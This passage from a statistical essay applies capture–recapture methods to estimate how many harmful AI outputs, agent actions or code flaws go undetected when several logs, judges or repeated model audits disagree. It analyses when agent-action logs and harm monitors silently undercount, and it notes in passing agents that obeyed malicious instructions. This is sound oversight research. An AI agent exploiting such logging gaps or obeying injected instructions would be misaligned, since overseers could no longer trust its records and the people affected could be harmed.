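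The earlier example in which graders A and B each pass half their findings to C shows the new method's advantage. Assuming no highest-order interaction gave an estimate of 9.7 outputs missed by all three, when the true number was 12.5. Among the outputs C missed, on average A and B both caught 3.125, and each caught 6.25 that the other missed. The new method uses only these counts, and its estimate is 6.25 × 6.25 ÷ 3.125 = 12.5. It works because A and B are independent among the outputs C missed. If B copied A's verdicts, this independence would fail and the estimate would be too low.

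The method also needs items in fewer combinations of lists. With five lists, a standard log-linear model requires some items in all 31 observable combinations. If the analyst applies the assumption to three of the lists, only seven combinations need items. But those seven contain only items that the other two lists missed. If the graders behind those two lists are good, they will miss few harmful outputs, and an estimate based on a handful of matches is imprecise.

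Dulce Rubio and Kennedy tested the method on seven lists containing 24,692 identified people who were killed or disappeared in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. They first merged the lists into three and assumed no highest-order interaction. Because some combinations of lists were very rare for some kinds of victim, the estimate was over 30 million, more than the population of Peru in 1980. Setting a minimum probability for each combination lowered the estimate, but the result depended on the minimum chosen. A minimum of 1% gave about 122,000 victims, 4% gave 70,000 and 10% gave 52,000.

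They then assumed that the two largest lists were independent among victims missing from the other five. With a 1% minimum, the estimate was about 67,000, with an interval from 50,000 to 84,000. As the minimum rose, the estimate soon levelled off at around 68,000. This is close to the Peruvian truth commission's original estimate of 69,000, though another reanalysis put the number at 48,000. Agreement with earlier estimates is weak evidence of accuracy, since nobody knows the true total and some of those estimates used the same two lists.

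The new assumption still can't be tested, so Dulce Rubio and Kennedy also allowed for limited violations of it. When they let the two lists' odds ratio among the remaining victims vary between about 0.82 and 1.22, the interval ran from 53,000 to 73,000. That range of odds ratios is much narrower than any that Sun and colleagues tried in Brussels.

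## Actions missing from an AI agent's logs: a test against the true count

Nobody knows the true totals in the Brussels, Kosovo and Peru studies, so those studies could not show which of their assumptions were right. Theodoro built a test system that keeps an exact count of an AI agent's actions, and used it to try capture–recapture on the agent's logs. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, and an action here is a tool call that changes something or sends data out. Each log serves as a reviewer that records some actions and misses others, and the missed count is the number of actions that no log recorded.

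Auditors have good ways to show that nobody altered a log, such as linking each line to the one before it with a cryptographic code. These methods can't show that the log is complete, because a line that the software never wrote leaves no break in the chain. Logs can lose lines without any tampering, for instance when a program that forwards them crashes. In Theodoro's experiments, a separate ledger records every action. The estimators don't use this ledger, so their estimates can be checked against it.

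### Log-linear models

Theodoro's estimators are log-linear models, which predict the expected count for each pattern of detection by multiplication. The calculation starts with the failures that nobody found and multiplies by a factor for each reviewer who found them. In the 40/30/20 example, the estimated missed count was 10. A's factor is 2 and B's is 1, so the model expects 10 × 2 = 20 failures on A's list alone, 10 × 1 = 10 on B's alone and 10 × 2 × 1 = 20 on both, which are the observed counts. A's factor is 2 because A finds two thirds of the failures and misses one third. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

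log(expected count) = base + A's term, if A found it + B's term, if B found it

An interaction term adds one more factor that applies only to failures both reviewers found. This factor is the reviewers' odds ratio, which the Lincoln–Petersen estimate fixes at 1.

With three reviewers, there are eight patterns of who caught a failure and who missed it, but only seven can be counted, because no one recorded the failures that all three missed. The full model has eight unknowns: a base, a term for each reviewer, a term for each of the three pairs and a term for all three together. Seven counts can't determine eight unknowns, so analysts usually set the three-way term to zero, as Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues note. They can then estimate how many failures all three reviewers missed while still allowing every pair of reviewers to be dependent.

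An invented example with two similar logs and a third record of a different kind shows how this works:

| | In both logs | First log only | Second log only | In neither log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the third record | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Not in the third record | 60 | 20 | 10 | unknown |

With all three pair terms, the model again divides the product of the odd cells by the product of the even cells. This gives 30 × 20 × 10 × 5 ÷ (60 × 10 × 5), or 10 missing actions.

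A simpler model keeps only the interaction between the two logs. The third record holds 45 of the 135 actions in the logs, or one third. If it also holds a third of the actions missing from both logs, then the five it shows are a third of 15, and the other 10 are missing from all three records. This is the Lincoln–Petersen calculation with the two logs merged into a single list. Without the third record, the same calculation on the two logs would estimate that five actions were missing from both, when the true number was 15.

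Both models are right here because the example has no other dependence. Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker explain in *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) that, in general, dropping interaction terms makes the estimate less variable but biases it if a dropped interaction is real. They also extended Chapman's correction to three or more lists. In their simulations with 100 items and three lists, the model with all three pair terms gave average estimates between 113 and 122. Adding one to each count in the denominator brought the averages to within one of the true total.

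Analysts often choose among these models with a fit score like the one Sun and colleagues tested. *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (2023) shows how this can lead to large errors. It reanalyses simulated data on 200,000 patients, in which one list refers patients to another, as in the study by Jones and colleagues. Seven different models fit the observed counts equally well, but their estimates range from about 153,000 to 877,000. One model gives 204,000, but an analyst could not identify it as the best from the counts, and following the usual conventions would lead them to report 307,000. In another simulation, with 5,000 cases, the model with the best score was usually one whose estimates averaged 3,040. Among the conventional models alone, it was almost always one whose estimates averaged 8,053.

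Capture–recapture estimates were also far from the known total in a real outbreak. In 1995, hepatitis A spread among students at a technical college in northern Taiwan. *Estimation of Population Size with Heterogeneous Catchability and Behavioural Dependence* (Chatterjee and Bhuyan, 2021) describes three lists of cases, from blood tests (135 names), hospital doctors (122) and questionnaires (126). Later screening of all the students put the true number at about 545. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* (Bailly, Daurès and colleagues, 2015) uses the same outbreak as a test case. The lists held 271 different students, a Lincoln–Petersen estimate gave 336 and a log-linear model gave about 1,300.

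### A live test with failing relays

Theodoro's main experiment avoided the choice of model by naming one in advance. Two programs that share no numbering replay recorded sessions in which AI agents worked through tickets, with later tickets correcting, reversing or deleting some of the earlier work. Each action can leave a trace in three places:

- the calling program's own record of the call
- the access log of the service that received it
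- the final state of the system, including any messages sent out

The first two are telemetry, records that software sends about its own activity as it runs. Each kind reaches the auditor through its own relay. In the main condition, the experiment stops both relays at the same moment and restarts them 15 to 45 seconds later. Records are lost because the software, on its default settings, gives up on some of them or skips them, not because anyone deletes them.

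The end state doesn't depend on the relays, but it shows an action only if nothing later overwrote or undid it, so it is missing about 40% of the actions. Each run lasts about two minutes and contains 316 to 353 actions. On average, the calling programs' records lost 19% of the actions and the access logs lost 30%. About 23 actions per run, or 6.8%, were not in any record.

Theodoro's model has a single interaction, between the two kinds of telemetry, so its estimate is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate with "any telemetry" as one list and the end state as the other. Adding up the 277 runs that passed the experiment's integrity checks gives this table, with the bottom right cells filled in from the ledger:

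| | In the end state | Not in the end state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In at least one telemetry log | 46,294 | 30,323 | 76,617 |
| In neither telemetry log | 9,223 | 6,252 | 15,475 |
| Total | 55,517 | 36,575 | 92,092 |

The estimated missed count is 30,323 × 9,223 ÷ 46,294, or 6,041, which is about 3% below the true 6,252. The estimate is close because the end state shows nearly the same share of the actions in the telemetry (60.4%) as of those missing from it (59.6%). These figures are averages over many runs, and the estimate for a single run can be much further off.

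The median error for a single run was 3.9 actions. The median 95% interval was 32 actions wide, which is narrow relative to a total of around 330 but wider than the average missed count of 23.

The interval also had to allow for outages, which remove many neighbouring actions at once. Theodoro compared detection patterns across sessions and widened the interval when the patterns varied more than chance would explain.

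### How often the interval was right

Theodoro planned 300 runs of the main condition and excluded 23 before testing the estimate, mostly because calls went out late or a program wasn't ready. During most of the excluded runs, the laptop went to sleep or was running on battery. In the remaining 277 runs, the interval contained the true count 269 times, a coverage of 97.1%. The uncertainty range for that coverage is 94.4% to 98.5%, which is above the 90% threshold Theodoro set in advance.

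If the 23 excluded runs count as misses, coverage is 269 out of 300, or 89.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.7% to 92.6%. Counted this way, the experiment doesn't settle whether the method meets the threshold. But 20 of the excluded runs left full records, and when Theodoro scored them afterwards, 19 of their intervals contained the true count, so the exclusions probably didn't hide many bad results.

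Each run also draws its 24 sessions from the same pool of 72, so a few unusual sessions could affect many runs. Theodoro estimated that this makes the variance of the coverage figure about 2.9 times what it would be for independent runs. The method would still pass if the variance were four times as large, but the data can't rule out a factor of seven or more.

The result depends entirely on the end state. With only the two telemetry logs, the interval around a Chapman estimate included the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and its median width was only 3.6 actions. On average, about 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and the estimate accounted for fewer than two of them. Because the relays fail together, the logs agree closely on everything outside the outage, and this agreement makes both logs appear nearly complete in the estimate. The odds ratio between the logs, calculated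 from these averages, was about 35, far above the highest limit that Sun and colleagues tried in Brussels.

Theodoro's log-linear model does little to improve the point estimate. A plain Chapman estimate, again with any telemetry as one list and the end state as the other, was just as accurate, with a median error of 4.0 actions. The chosen method's advantage is its wider interval, because the Chapman estimate's ordinary symmetric interval contained the true count in only 250 of the 277 runs.

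Theodoro also tried intervals that let the odds ratio between the telemetry and the end state lie anywhere from 1 to a stated limit:

| Interval | Runs covered, out of 277 | Mean width in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | 269 | 32.6 |
| Odds ratio of 1 | 250 | 23.9 |
| Odds ratio from 1 to 1.25 | 263 | 32.1 |
| Odds ratio from 1 to 1.5 | 271 | 40.3 |
| Odds ratio from 1 to 2 | 271 | 56.6 |

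Raising the odds ratio limit from 1.5 to 2 made the intervals much wider without covering the true count in any more runs. In four of the six runs still missed, the estimate was too high, and a limit that allows only positive dependence can't correct that. In the other two, the telemetry contained every action found in the end state, so the estimated missed count was zero, and multiplying it by a larger odds ratio left it at zero. The estimate is also zero when a tester's third reviewer finds nothing new, which doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

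Theodoro picked these limits after seeing the results. The odds ratio that would have made the estimate exactly right had a median of 1.04, and in half of the runs it was between 0.83 and 1.29. An auditor of another system wouldn't know that such low limits were adequate.

The low dependence is also partly due to the experiment's schedule. The end state shows only 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session but 81% of those from the last fifth, because later work has had less time to be overwritten. Sessions started at different times over a span of 100 seconds, so each outage hit some sessions near the start and others near the end. If every outage had removed the first fifth of every session, the estimate would have been too low by about one action for every three lost. This could happen at a company whose agents all start work at the same hour.

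One author designed the rig, the tasks and the estimator, and chose the estimator after a pilot on the same rig. The agents' sessions were recordings, so no agent could react when something went wrong. The experiment used one layout and one outage per run in the main condition, and nobody tried to hide actions. It shows that the method can recover the number of missed actions under real data loss, but not how often real deployments would meet the same conditions.

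### Failures without warning

Four earlier studies by Theodoro show what happens when the conditions don't hold. Live agents handled tickets about customers and orders or about computer infrastructure, and three complete records captured their actions: the agent software's own trace, the log of a gateway that the calls passed through, and the difference between the system's state before and after. Theodoro then deleted lines in simulation and estimated the total again, usually thousands of times. In these studies a fit score chose the pair interactions. Coverage should have been about 95%:

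| Problem | Coverage with the problem | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inexact matching, customer tickets | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Inexact matching, infrastructure tickets | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A batch tool whose actions no log lists separately | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| A log loses all of a script's actions together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| Loss 20% higher for actions the end state can't show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
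| Loss in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |
| A quality factor shared by all three logs | 19.4% | 95.2% |

Inexact matching pairs records by what the action did instead of by an identifier. Two actions with the same effect can then look like one action in two logs, and the model treats this false overlap as dependence. The study of customer tickets initially passed the 90% bar with 94.0% coverage, but fell below it when Theodoro repeated the study with 30 new sets of random deletions. Identifiers also have to be reliable. Duplicating 5% of the lines in all three logs reduced coverage to 9.4%.

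The batch tool let the agent run a script of many operations in one call. The agent used it for 86% of its actions, but the trace and the gateway recorded only the call. In 99.5% of the simulations, the estimate still showed that some actions were missing, but it also did so when nothing was wrong. A reported gap would therefore give an auditor no reason to suspect that a whole route was missing from the logs.

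The estimate is most misleading when the logs lose some kinds of action more often than others. Some actions, such as those a later step reverses, leave nothing in the end state. If the other logs also lose these actions more often, the actions missing from those logs are less likely than the rest to appear in the end state. Suppose the telemetry loses 56 actions, and the end state shows 45% of those but 60% of the rest. About 31 actions are then missing from every record, but the live study's formula gives an estimate of about 17.

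In the simulation, a 10% excess in this loss reduced coverage to 64.7%, and a 20% excess reduced it to 18.7%. In a repeat of the 20% case with different random deletions, coverage was 25.4% and the average interval was 46 actions wide, compared with 39 when nothing was wrong. Coverage rose again with greater excess loss, reaching 90.7% at an 80% excess, but only because the average interval had grown to 1,900 actions. A 20% excess is more dangerous because it gives a plausible interval that is usually wrong, while an interval 1,900 actions wide is obviously useless.

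Losses in blocks make the interval too narrow because 12 neighbouring actions that disappear together give much less information than 12 that disappear separately. Widening the interval to reflect the variation between sessions, as in the live study, raised coverage to 95.2% but made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide. The same remedy helped little with the shared quality factor, which makes all three logs lose more in a bad session and less in a good one. The logs then tend to miss the same actions, just as graders do when some outputs are subtle. In a related simulation, the wider interval raised coverage only from 43.2% to 49.5%.

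All the deletions in these four studies were simulated, and Theodoro ran the analyses in the last three rows of the table only after seeing the main results. The percentages would change with different agents or rates of loss. The absence of a warning is less likely to change, because the model uses only actions that at least one log recorded. Those counts can show at most that the model doesn't fit the observed patterns, and the missing actions can violate the assumption without affecting that fit.

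### Six conditions for reviewers

Theodoro therefore proposes checking the design of the logging system and gives six conditions for relying on the estimate. Each has an equivalent for people or models reviewing outputs:

| Condition for logs | Equivalent for reviewers |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter already numbers every action | Nobody can check every output; if somebody can, that count is better |
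| Records match exactly between logs | Every reviewer reports the same identifier for the same output |
| At least two logs list each action on every route, and no log loses a batch as one | At least two reviewers examine every place where a failure can occur, and judge each item separately |
| One log is of a different kind | One reviewer uses different evidence or a different method |
| Actions that the other logs all lost are as visible to that log as the rest | Failures that the other reviewers all missed are as visible to that reviewer as the rest |
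| The interval allows for losses in blocks | The interval allows for reviewers missing related failures together |

No estimate is needed if a trusted counter numbers every action, because gaps in the numbers give the missing count directly. In Theodoro's simulations, such a counter kept its coverage when loss depended on the kind of action, while the capture–recapture estimate failed. But when 5% of the actions bypassed the gateway and never received a number, the counter's coverage fell to 0.2% and the estimate's was still 92.6%.

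The third condition fails if a harmful step happens in a tool call and all but one of the graders read only the agent's final reply. It also fails if graders mark whole conversations when the tester wants to count harmful messages. The sixth condition matters when a test set contains many variations on a few prompts. A grader who misunderstands one prompt may pass every harmful answer to it, so the tester learns much less about the grader from 100 harmful outputs to five prompts than from 100 harmful outputs to separate prompts.

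You can check the first three conditions by looking at how the review works, but not the fifth, because it concerns failures that most of the reviewers did not find. Using a reviewer of a different kind makes the fifth condition more plausible but doesn't guarantee that it holds.

### Reading the transcript or inspecting the result

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested this kind of reviewer on AI agents that had caused known harms. They used the same language model as a judge in two ways. One version read the transcript of what the agent did and said. The other couldn't see the transcript but could inspect the files, accounts and other parts of the system that the agent left behind. The last column of the table applies the Lincoln–Petersen formula to their counts:

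| Environment | Both judges found it | System judge only | Transcript judge only | Neither | Estimated neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Web browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Desktop computer tasks | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 1.5 |
| All | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 | 5.0 |

The transcript judge alone found 60% of the 127 harms, the system judge alone found 78%, and together they found 86%, so the second judge was worth having. However, the estimate of how many harms both judges missed was 5, and the true number was 18. Even 5 makes the method look more accurate than it was, because the separate estimates for the three environments add up to only about two. Combining environments in which the judges have different strengths raises the estimate, as with the security and style specialists.

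The desktop tasks show where the fifth condition fails. In several of the harms there, the agent obeyed a malicious instruction without changing anything, so the system judge had nothing to find. If the transcript judge also tends to overlook such harms, they are missing from both lists. The odds ratio for these tasks was 33 × 14 ÷ (6 × 8), or 9.6, even though the two judges saw different evidence.

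Setia and colleagues found that a single judge given both sources of evidence missed more harms than the system judge and investigated less. On the desktop tasks, it averaged 12.6 tool calls per case, compared with 24.1 for the system judge. It would also provide only one list, and capture–recapture needs the overlap between at least two.

Reviewers can also use different methods on the same evidence. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, compares a language-model judge with a grader that includes fixed checks on the details of tool calls. The judge read the full transcript and the grader's source code, yet missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader found. Adding the system's audit logs made no difference to those 12, so the judge missed them because it could not apply the rules exactly. The comparison does not count violations that both missed.

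*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) uses a similar pairing to count directly some of the failures that a language-model judge missed. It reports how often the judge labels an agent's behaviour safe when a rule-based check of the final state finds concrete damage. The check also misses some failures, because it marks an unsafe attempt as safe if the attempt changed nothing.

A reviewer may be unable to detect some types of fault at all. The rule checker in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a comparison of automated judges, caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. Imagine 60 faults, ten of each type, and a second reviewer who catches 80% of the four types and 20% of the other two. The checker finds 40 faults and the second reviewer finds 36, with 32 in common. Together they find 44, so the estimated total of 45 implies that they missed one fault, when they actually missed 16. If the second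 reviewer instead caught 60% of every type, the estimate would be exactly 60, even though the checker would still miss a third of the faults. The tester can at least read the checker's rules in advance and report an estimate for only the four types it can detect.

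## Repeated code audits by one language model

Developers now use language models to search code for security flaws. Running the same model again is the cheapest way to add a second reviewer. Two runs on the same code often give different lists of flaws, so they can seem like separate reviewers.

Repeated runs of one model suit capture–recapture better than human reviewers do in one respect. If every run starts afresh with the same code and prompt, no run can copy another, and each has the same chance p of reporting a given flaw. The runs are therefore independent for each flaw and equally good at finding it, as Chao's lower bound requires. But a flaw that is hard for the model to detect is equally hard in every run, and a flaw with a p of zero stays hidden however often the tester repeats the audit.

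A scanner that applies fixed rules is the extreme case because it produces the same list every time. Two runs overlap completely, so the estimated number of missed failures is zero, no matter how many the scanner missed.

### Five runs on ten small applications

For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models audit ten small JavaScript applications, five times each, with the same prompt. The answer key was a list of 44 findings from Snyk Code, a rule-based scanner made by the researchers' employer, Snyk. The models could read the applications' code but not the key.

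With each configuration counted separately, the models matched 158 distinct findings in the key, and 134 of them appeared in all five runs. The models also reported 161 distinct findings that were not in the key. These varied much more between runs, with 80 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five.

Since there are 44 findings and five configurations, the models could have matched 220, so they never reported 62. The jackknife adds four fifths of the findings that exactly one run reported. Tal and colleagues do not say how many of the 24 less stable matches appeared only once, so the table gives the most that the jackknife could add, by assuming that all of them did:

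| Configuration | Matched at least once | Matched in all five runs | Most the jackknife could add | Never reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 | 25 | 0 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 26 | 25 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Max | 35 | 26 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 36 | 29 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 High | 36 | 29 | 5.6 | 8 |
| All | 158 | 134 | 19.2 | 62 |

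Even this maximum is less than a third of the number of failures never reported. A Lincoln–Petersen estimate from an average pair of runs would put the total between 144 and 158, whereas the key allows 220.

Opus 4.6 Medium was the most consistent configuration and also missed the most findings. It matched the same 25 findings in every run, so all the usual estimators would put the number it missed at zero, but it never reported the other 19 in the key. Of the 17 types of flaw in the key, it found every instance of ten in every run, including command injection and hardcoded passwords, and never found any instance of four others.

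Snyk's own product defines the answer key, so the key is not an independent list of the real flaws. A security expert might dismiss some of the 62 unreported findings. The key also has gaps. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a database flaw that Snyk Code had not listed, and Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right. In a post about the study, Snyk (2026) proposed a separate track with an answer key that outsiders could review.

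### Three runs on WordPress plugins

An independent study, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar pattern. The researchers gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for website software. Each plugin contained one publicly documented flaw that the researchers had confirmed they could exploit. They ran each model three times on each of the 20 combinations of five prompts and four plugins.

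Neef and colleagues report how many of the 20 flaws each model found in each run, and how often all three runs had the same outcome. For four of the models, these figures are enough to work out the full pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, found 10, 10 and 9, and its outcome varied for only one combination. It must therefore have found nine every time, one twice and ten never. The last column applies Chao's formula to these patterns:

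| Model | Found in all three runs | Found in one or two | Never found | Chao's estimate of never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 8 | 3 | 9 | 1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |

Again, the most consistent model, Gemini, left the most undetected. Across the four models, a total of 32 combinations had a flaw that the model never found, but the estimates add up to about two. The test is small, since the 20 combinations involve only four different flaws.

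All five of Claude's failures involved the same flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin, which no model found in any of 90 attempts. The plugin makes visitors' comments safe to display, then edits the result in a way that can undo the protection. The reasoning logs show that the models that examined this code concluded that the first step had made it safe. The flaw also requires a setting that is off by default, and the models may have assumed that nobody would turn it on. In the other 15 combinations, Claude found the flaw in at least one of three runs, although it found fewer than 13 of these 15 per run on average. Repeating the audit was worthwhile for flaws that Claude sometimes found, and Chao's estimate of 15.4 was about right for those.

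### When the runs disagree

Two runs may still give too low an estimate, even of the findings a model can report. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten runs of the same scan of Pillow, an image-processing library. In each run, fixed rules picked out candidate places in the code and a language model judged them. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together, the runs reported 243 distinct findings, of which only 56 appeared in all ten.

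On average, one run gave about 134 findings and a second added 32 new ones, so two runs shared about 102. The capture–recapture estimate of the total is therefore 134 × 134 ÷ 102, or about 176, well below the 243 that ten runs found. Chao's estimate from all ten runs was about 302. The paper describes this as the number of places the system could ever report, "not an estimate of the true number of vulnerabilities in Pillow".

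Confirmed flaws can vary more between runs than the matched findings in Snyk's study did. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two runs of each model, counting only security flaws that survived review. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run appeared in both. If both runs found the same number of flaws, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total would be 30% higher than their combined count at 35% overlap and 1% higher at 83%.

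*Mjolnir* (2026), a study of language-model agents that search firmware and hardware designs, found even less repetition. Five runs of one model reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in one run and five in two. Chao's formula predicts about 20 more. This kind of result is a good reason to keep running the model. When runs report nearly all the same issues, there is reason to stop running that model, but the code may still be unsafe.

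Disagreement can also come from mistakes. Applying Chao's formula to the 161 findings outside Snyk's key predicts another 107. Some of those would be real flaws that the scanner overlooked, but others would be false alarms.

### False flags can hide an undercount

A reviewer's precision is the share of its reports that are real. If A has found 50 real failures with a precision of 0.8, A's list contains 50 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 items. False flags lengthen both reviewers' lists in this way. If no false flag appears on both lists, the overlap still contains only real failures, so

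estimate with false flags = estimate without them ÷ (precision of A × precision of B)

With a precision of 0.8 for both reviewers, the estimate is 1 ÷ 0.64, or 1.56 times as large.

In the example of 50 blatant and 50 subtle outputs, each grader caught 50, both caught 34 and the estimate was 73.5. If each grader also flags an average of 12.5 harmless outputs, and never the same ones, the estimate rises to 62.5 × 62.5 ÷ 34, or 115, which is above the true total of 100. If about 86% of each grader's flags were correct, the estimate would be 100. A tester who compared that estimate with the true total would think the method worked, even though the false flags had only offset a large underestimate.

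False flags that both graders raise have the opposite effect, because they add to the overlap:

| False flags in common, out of 12.5 each | Items on both lists | Lincoln–Petersen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 115 |
| 5 | 39 | 100 |
| 12.5 | 46.5 | 84 |

Repeated runs of one model are especially likely to share false positives. One of Snyk's test applications contains a function that looks like a database query but only prints the text it receives. All 25 model runs reported it as a database flaw. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a finding is real.

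Snyk's counts show how the errors could cancel. A tester without the answer key would combine the matched and unmatched findings, for a total of 319. Chao's formula would add 53 to 180 unseen findings, depending on how often the 24 less stable matches appeared. The lower figure is close to the 62 findings in the key that the models never reported, but only by coincidence, because it comes mostly from the findings outside the key.

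Testers can remove false flags by checking the reports, starting with those that only one reviewer made. In the example without shared false flags, 80% of the items on A's list are real, but only 56% of the items that A alone flagged are (16 of 28.5). Removing the false flags lowers the estimate from 115 to 73.5, which is further from the true total. The lower estimate is still better to report, because a tester who knows that the remaining error comes from uneven visibility can treat it as a minimum.

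### Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw

Takamatsu and colleagues' study of an AI-written computer proof isolates the effect of false flags, because one of its two lists was complete and correct. Let C be the number of items on the complete list, T the number on the other list and M the number on both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is C × T ÷ M, and the true total is C, so the estimate is too high by a factor of T ÷ M. This factor is one divided by the second list's precision, which is what the false-flag formula gives when A's precision is 1. Uneven visibility causes no undercount here, because the complete list includes every item, whether easy or hard to find.

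In a sample of 1,000 files, the complete index recorded 74,660 cases in which one file used something defined in another. The simple text search proposed 14,704, of which 12,025 were genuine, giving a capture–recapture estimate of about 91,300. A more careful search found 45% of the real uses instead of 16%, but the estimate improved only because precision rose from 81.8% to 87.4%, which lowered the ratio of the estimate to the true number from 1.22 to 1.14. Sampling error was negligible, and the 95% interval for the simple search, 90,654 to 91,930, was well above the true number.

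Most of the false hits arose because different parts of the proof use the same short names, so the search matched some uses to the wrong definitions. Takamatsu and colleagues compare these hits to the "ghost" animals that ecologists create when they misread a genetic sample and record a known animal as a new one.

Reviewers create ghosts too when nobody matches their two descriptions of one real flaw. If whoever compares the lists recognises only a share r of the true matches, the estimate is divided by r. Combining this with the other two errors gives, for equally good reviewers whose false flags never coincide,

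estimate ≈ true total ÷ [(1 + CV²) × precision of A × precision of B × r]

If only 90% of the two graders' matches were recognised, the estimate would rise from 115 to 128. Matching too loosely inflates the overlap, as it did with Theodoro's log records, and so lowers the estimate.

Neef and colleagues had a fairly easy matching task, because they knew which flaw they were looking for. Two of them searched each report for keywords, then compared the type of flaw, the affected address and the input parameter with the published description. The two disagreed in fewer than five cases. But the 360 reports contained more than 1,600 findings, and the researchers lacked the capacity to check them all. To estimate the total number of flaws in the plugins by capture–recapture, they would have had to check these findings and identify which ones described the same flaw.

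Snyk's study used a looser rule to match findings in the key than findings outside it. It credited a model with a finding in the key if the model reported the same type of flaw, even in a different file or line. Outside the key, it treated two reports as the same finding only if the type, file and line all agreed. Two runs that report the same flaw can therefore count as two findings if one cites the line where an attacker's input enters the program and the other cites the line where it does damage. This difference in rules probably explains part of why the matched findings were more stable than the rest.

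### Different prompts as reviewers

A tester can also vary the prompt between runs. Theodoro cites a preprint by Daishiro Hirashima, *VSAT* (2026), that uses capture–recapture to estimate the completeness of a language model's audit of a web application. *VSAT* treats each of several audit "lenses" as a reviewer. One prompt might tell the model to check passwords and logins, and another to check how the application handles uploaded files.

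Different prompts can expose flaws that a single prompt always misses. Prompts that divide up the work, as the security and style specialists do, raise the estimate, while any blind spots the prompts share because they use the same model lower it.

Models can miss a flaw even when told exactly which type to look for. Two of Neef and colleagues' five prompts gave the models this information, and on average these two worked better than the general prompts. However, none of the six models found the Responsive Lightbox flaw with either one.

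### Kinds of flaw and instances

Theodoro notes that *VSAT* counts kinds of finding rather than individual flaws. An audit can be nearly complete by one count and far from complete by the other. Opus 4.6 Medium found at least one instance of 13 of the 17 types in Snyk's key (76%), but only 25 of the 44 findings (57%). Tal and colleagues observed that models often reported one example of a repeated mistake without listing the rest.

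Suppose an application has ten kinds of flaw with four instances of each, and every run reports one instance of each kind. If flaws are counted by kind, two runs have identical lists and appear to have missed nothing. If they are counted by instance and each run picks its instances at random, two runs will share 2.5 instances on average, and the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 2.5 = 40, which is correct. But if the model always picks the most obvious instance of each kind, the two lists are identical and the estimate is 10.

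Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, planted between one and nine flaws in each file and asked models to list the distinct types. In C programs, the share that Llama 3.3 found fell from 94% with one flaw per file to 46% with nine, but in Python it rose from 51% to 59%. The models are now old, but Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, in *MultiVulnBench*, report the same general decline on a set of 20,000 files.

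Safety testers face the same choice of what to count. They need the number of harmful outputs to calculate a failure rate, but a developer deciding what to fix may care more about the number of kinds of harm. Kinds also differ in how easy they are to find because some occur more often, and a reviewer can discover a kind through any of its instances. If a grader has a 30% chance of catching each harmful output, independently of the others, it has a 97% chance of discovering a kind of harm that occurs ten times and a 30% chance of discovering one that occurs once.

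## Panels of graders counting harmful outputs

To estimate how many harmful outputs a whole panel of graders missed, a tester first stores a fixed set of outputs. Each grader marks every output as harmful or not, without seeing the other graders' marks. People then check each flagged output and discard the false flags. The estimators need only the number of confirmed harmful outputs that each grader caught and the number that more than one grader caught.

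Suppose the set contains 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. The graders are the pair from earlier, who each catch 80% of 50 blatant outputs and 20% of 50 subtle ones. Both catch 34, each catches another 16 alone, and both miss 34:

| Source of the figure | Harmful outputs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One grader's confirmed flags | 50 | 0.50% |
| Both graders' confirmed flags | 66 | 0.66% |
| Lincoln–Petersen estimate | 73.5 | 0.74% |
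| True number | 100 | 1.00% |

The estimate makes up less than a quarter of the difference between the raw rate of 0.66% and the true rate.

People have to confirm the flags because there are so many harmless outputs. If each grader wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,900 harmless outputs, it would raise 99 false flags alongside its 50 correct ones. The two lists of 149 would share about 35 outputs, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of harmful outputs would be about 630.

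The people who confirm flags also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for human errors in the labels used to measure a model grader. The correction needs known human error rates and assumes that people and the model err independently among outputs with the same true label. If people also find the subtle outputs hard to recognise, they will reject some correct flags on them. If they reject all of those flags, the estimate falls from 73.5 to 50.

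### The outputs that nobody flagged

Unlike a biologist, who doesn't know how many animals went uncaught, a tester knows exactly how many outputs no grader flagged. In the example there are 9,934, of which 9,900 are harmless and 34 are harmful. The total number of harmful outputs therefore can't exceed 10,000, however strongly the graders depend on each other, but this limit doesn't help when failures are rare. The tester can also estimate how many harmful outputs were missed by having people read a random sample of the 9,934, which requires no assumption about how the graders' errors are related.

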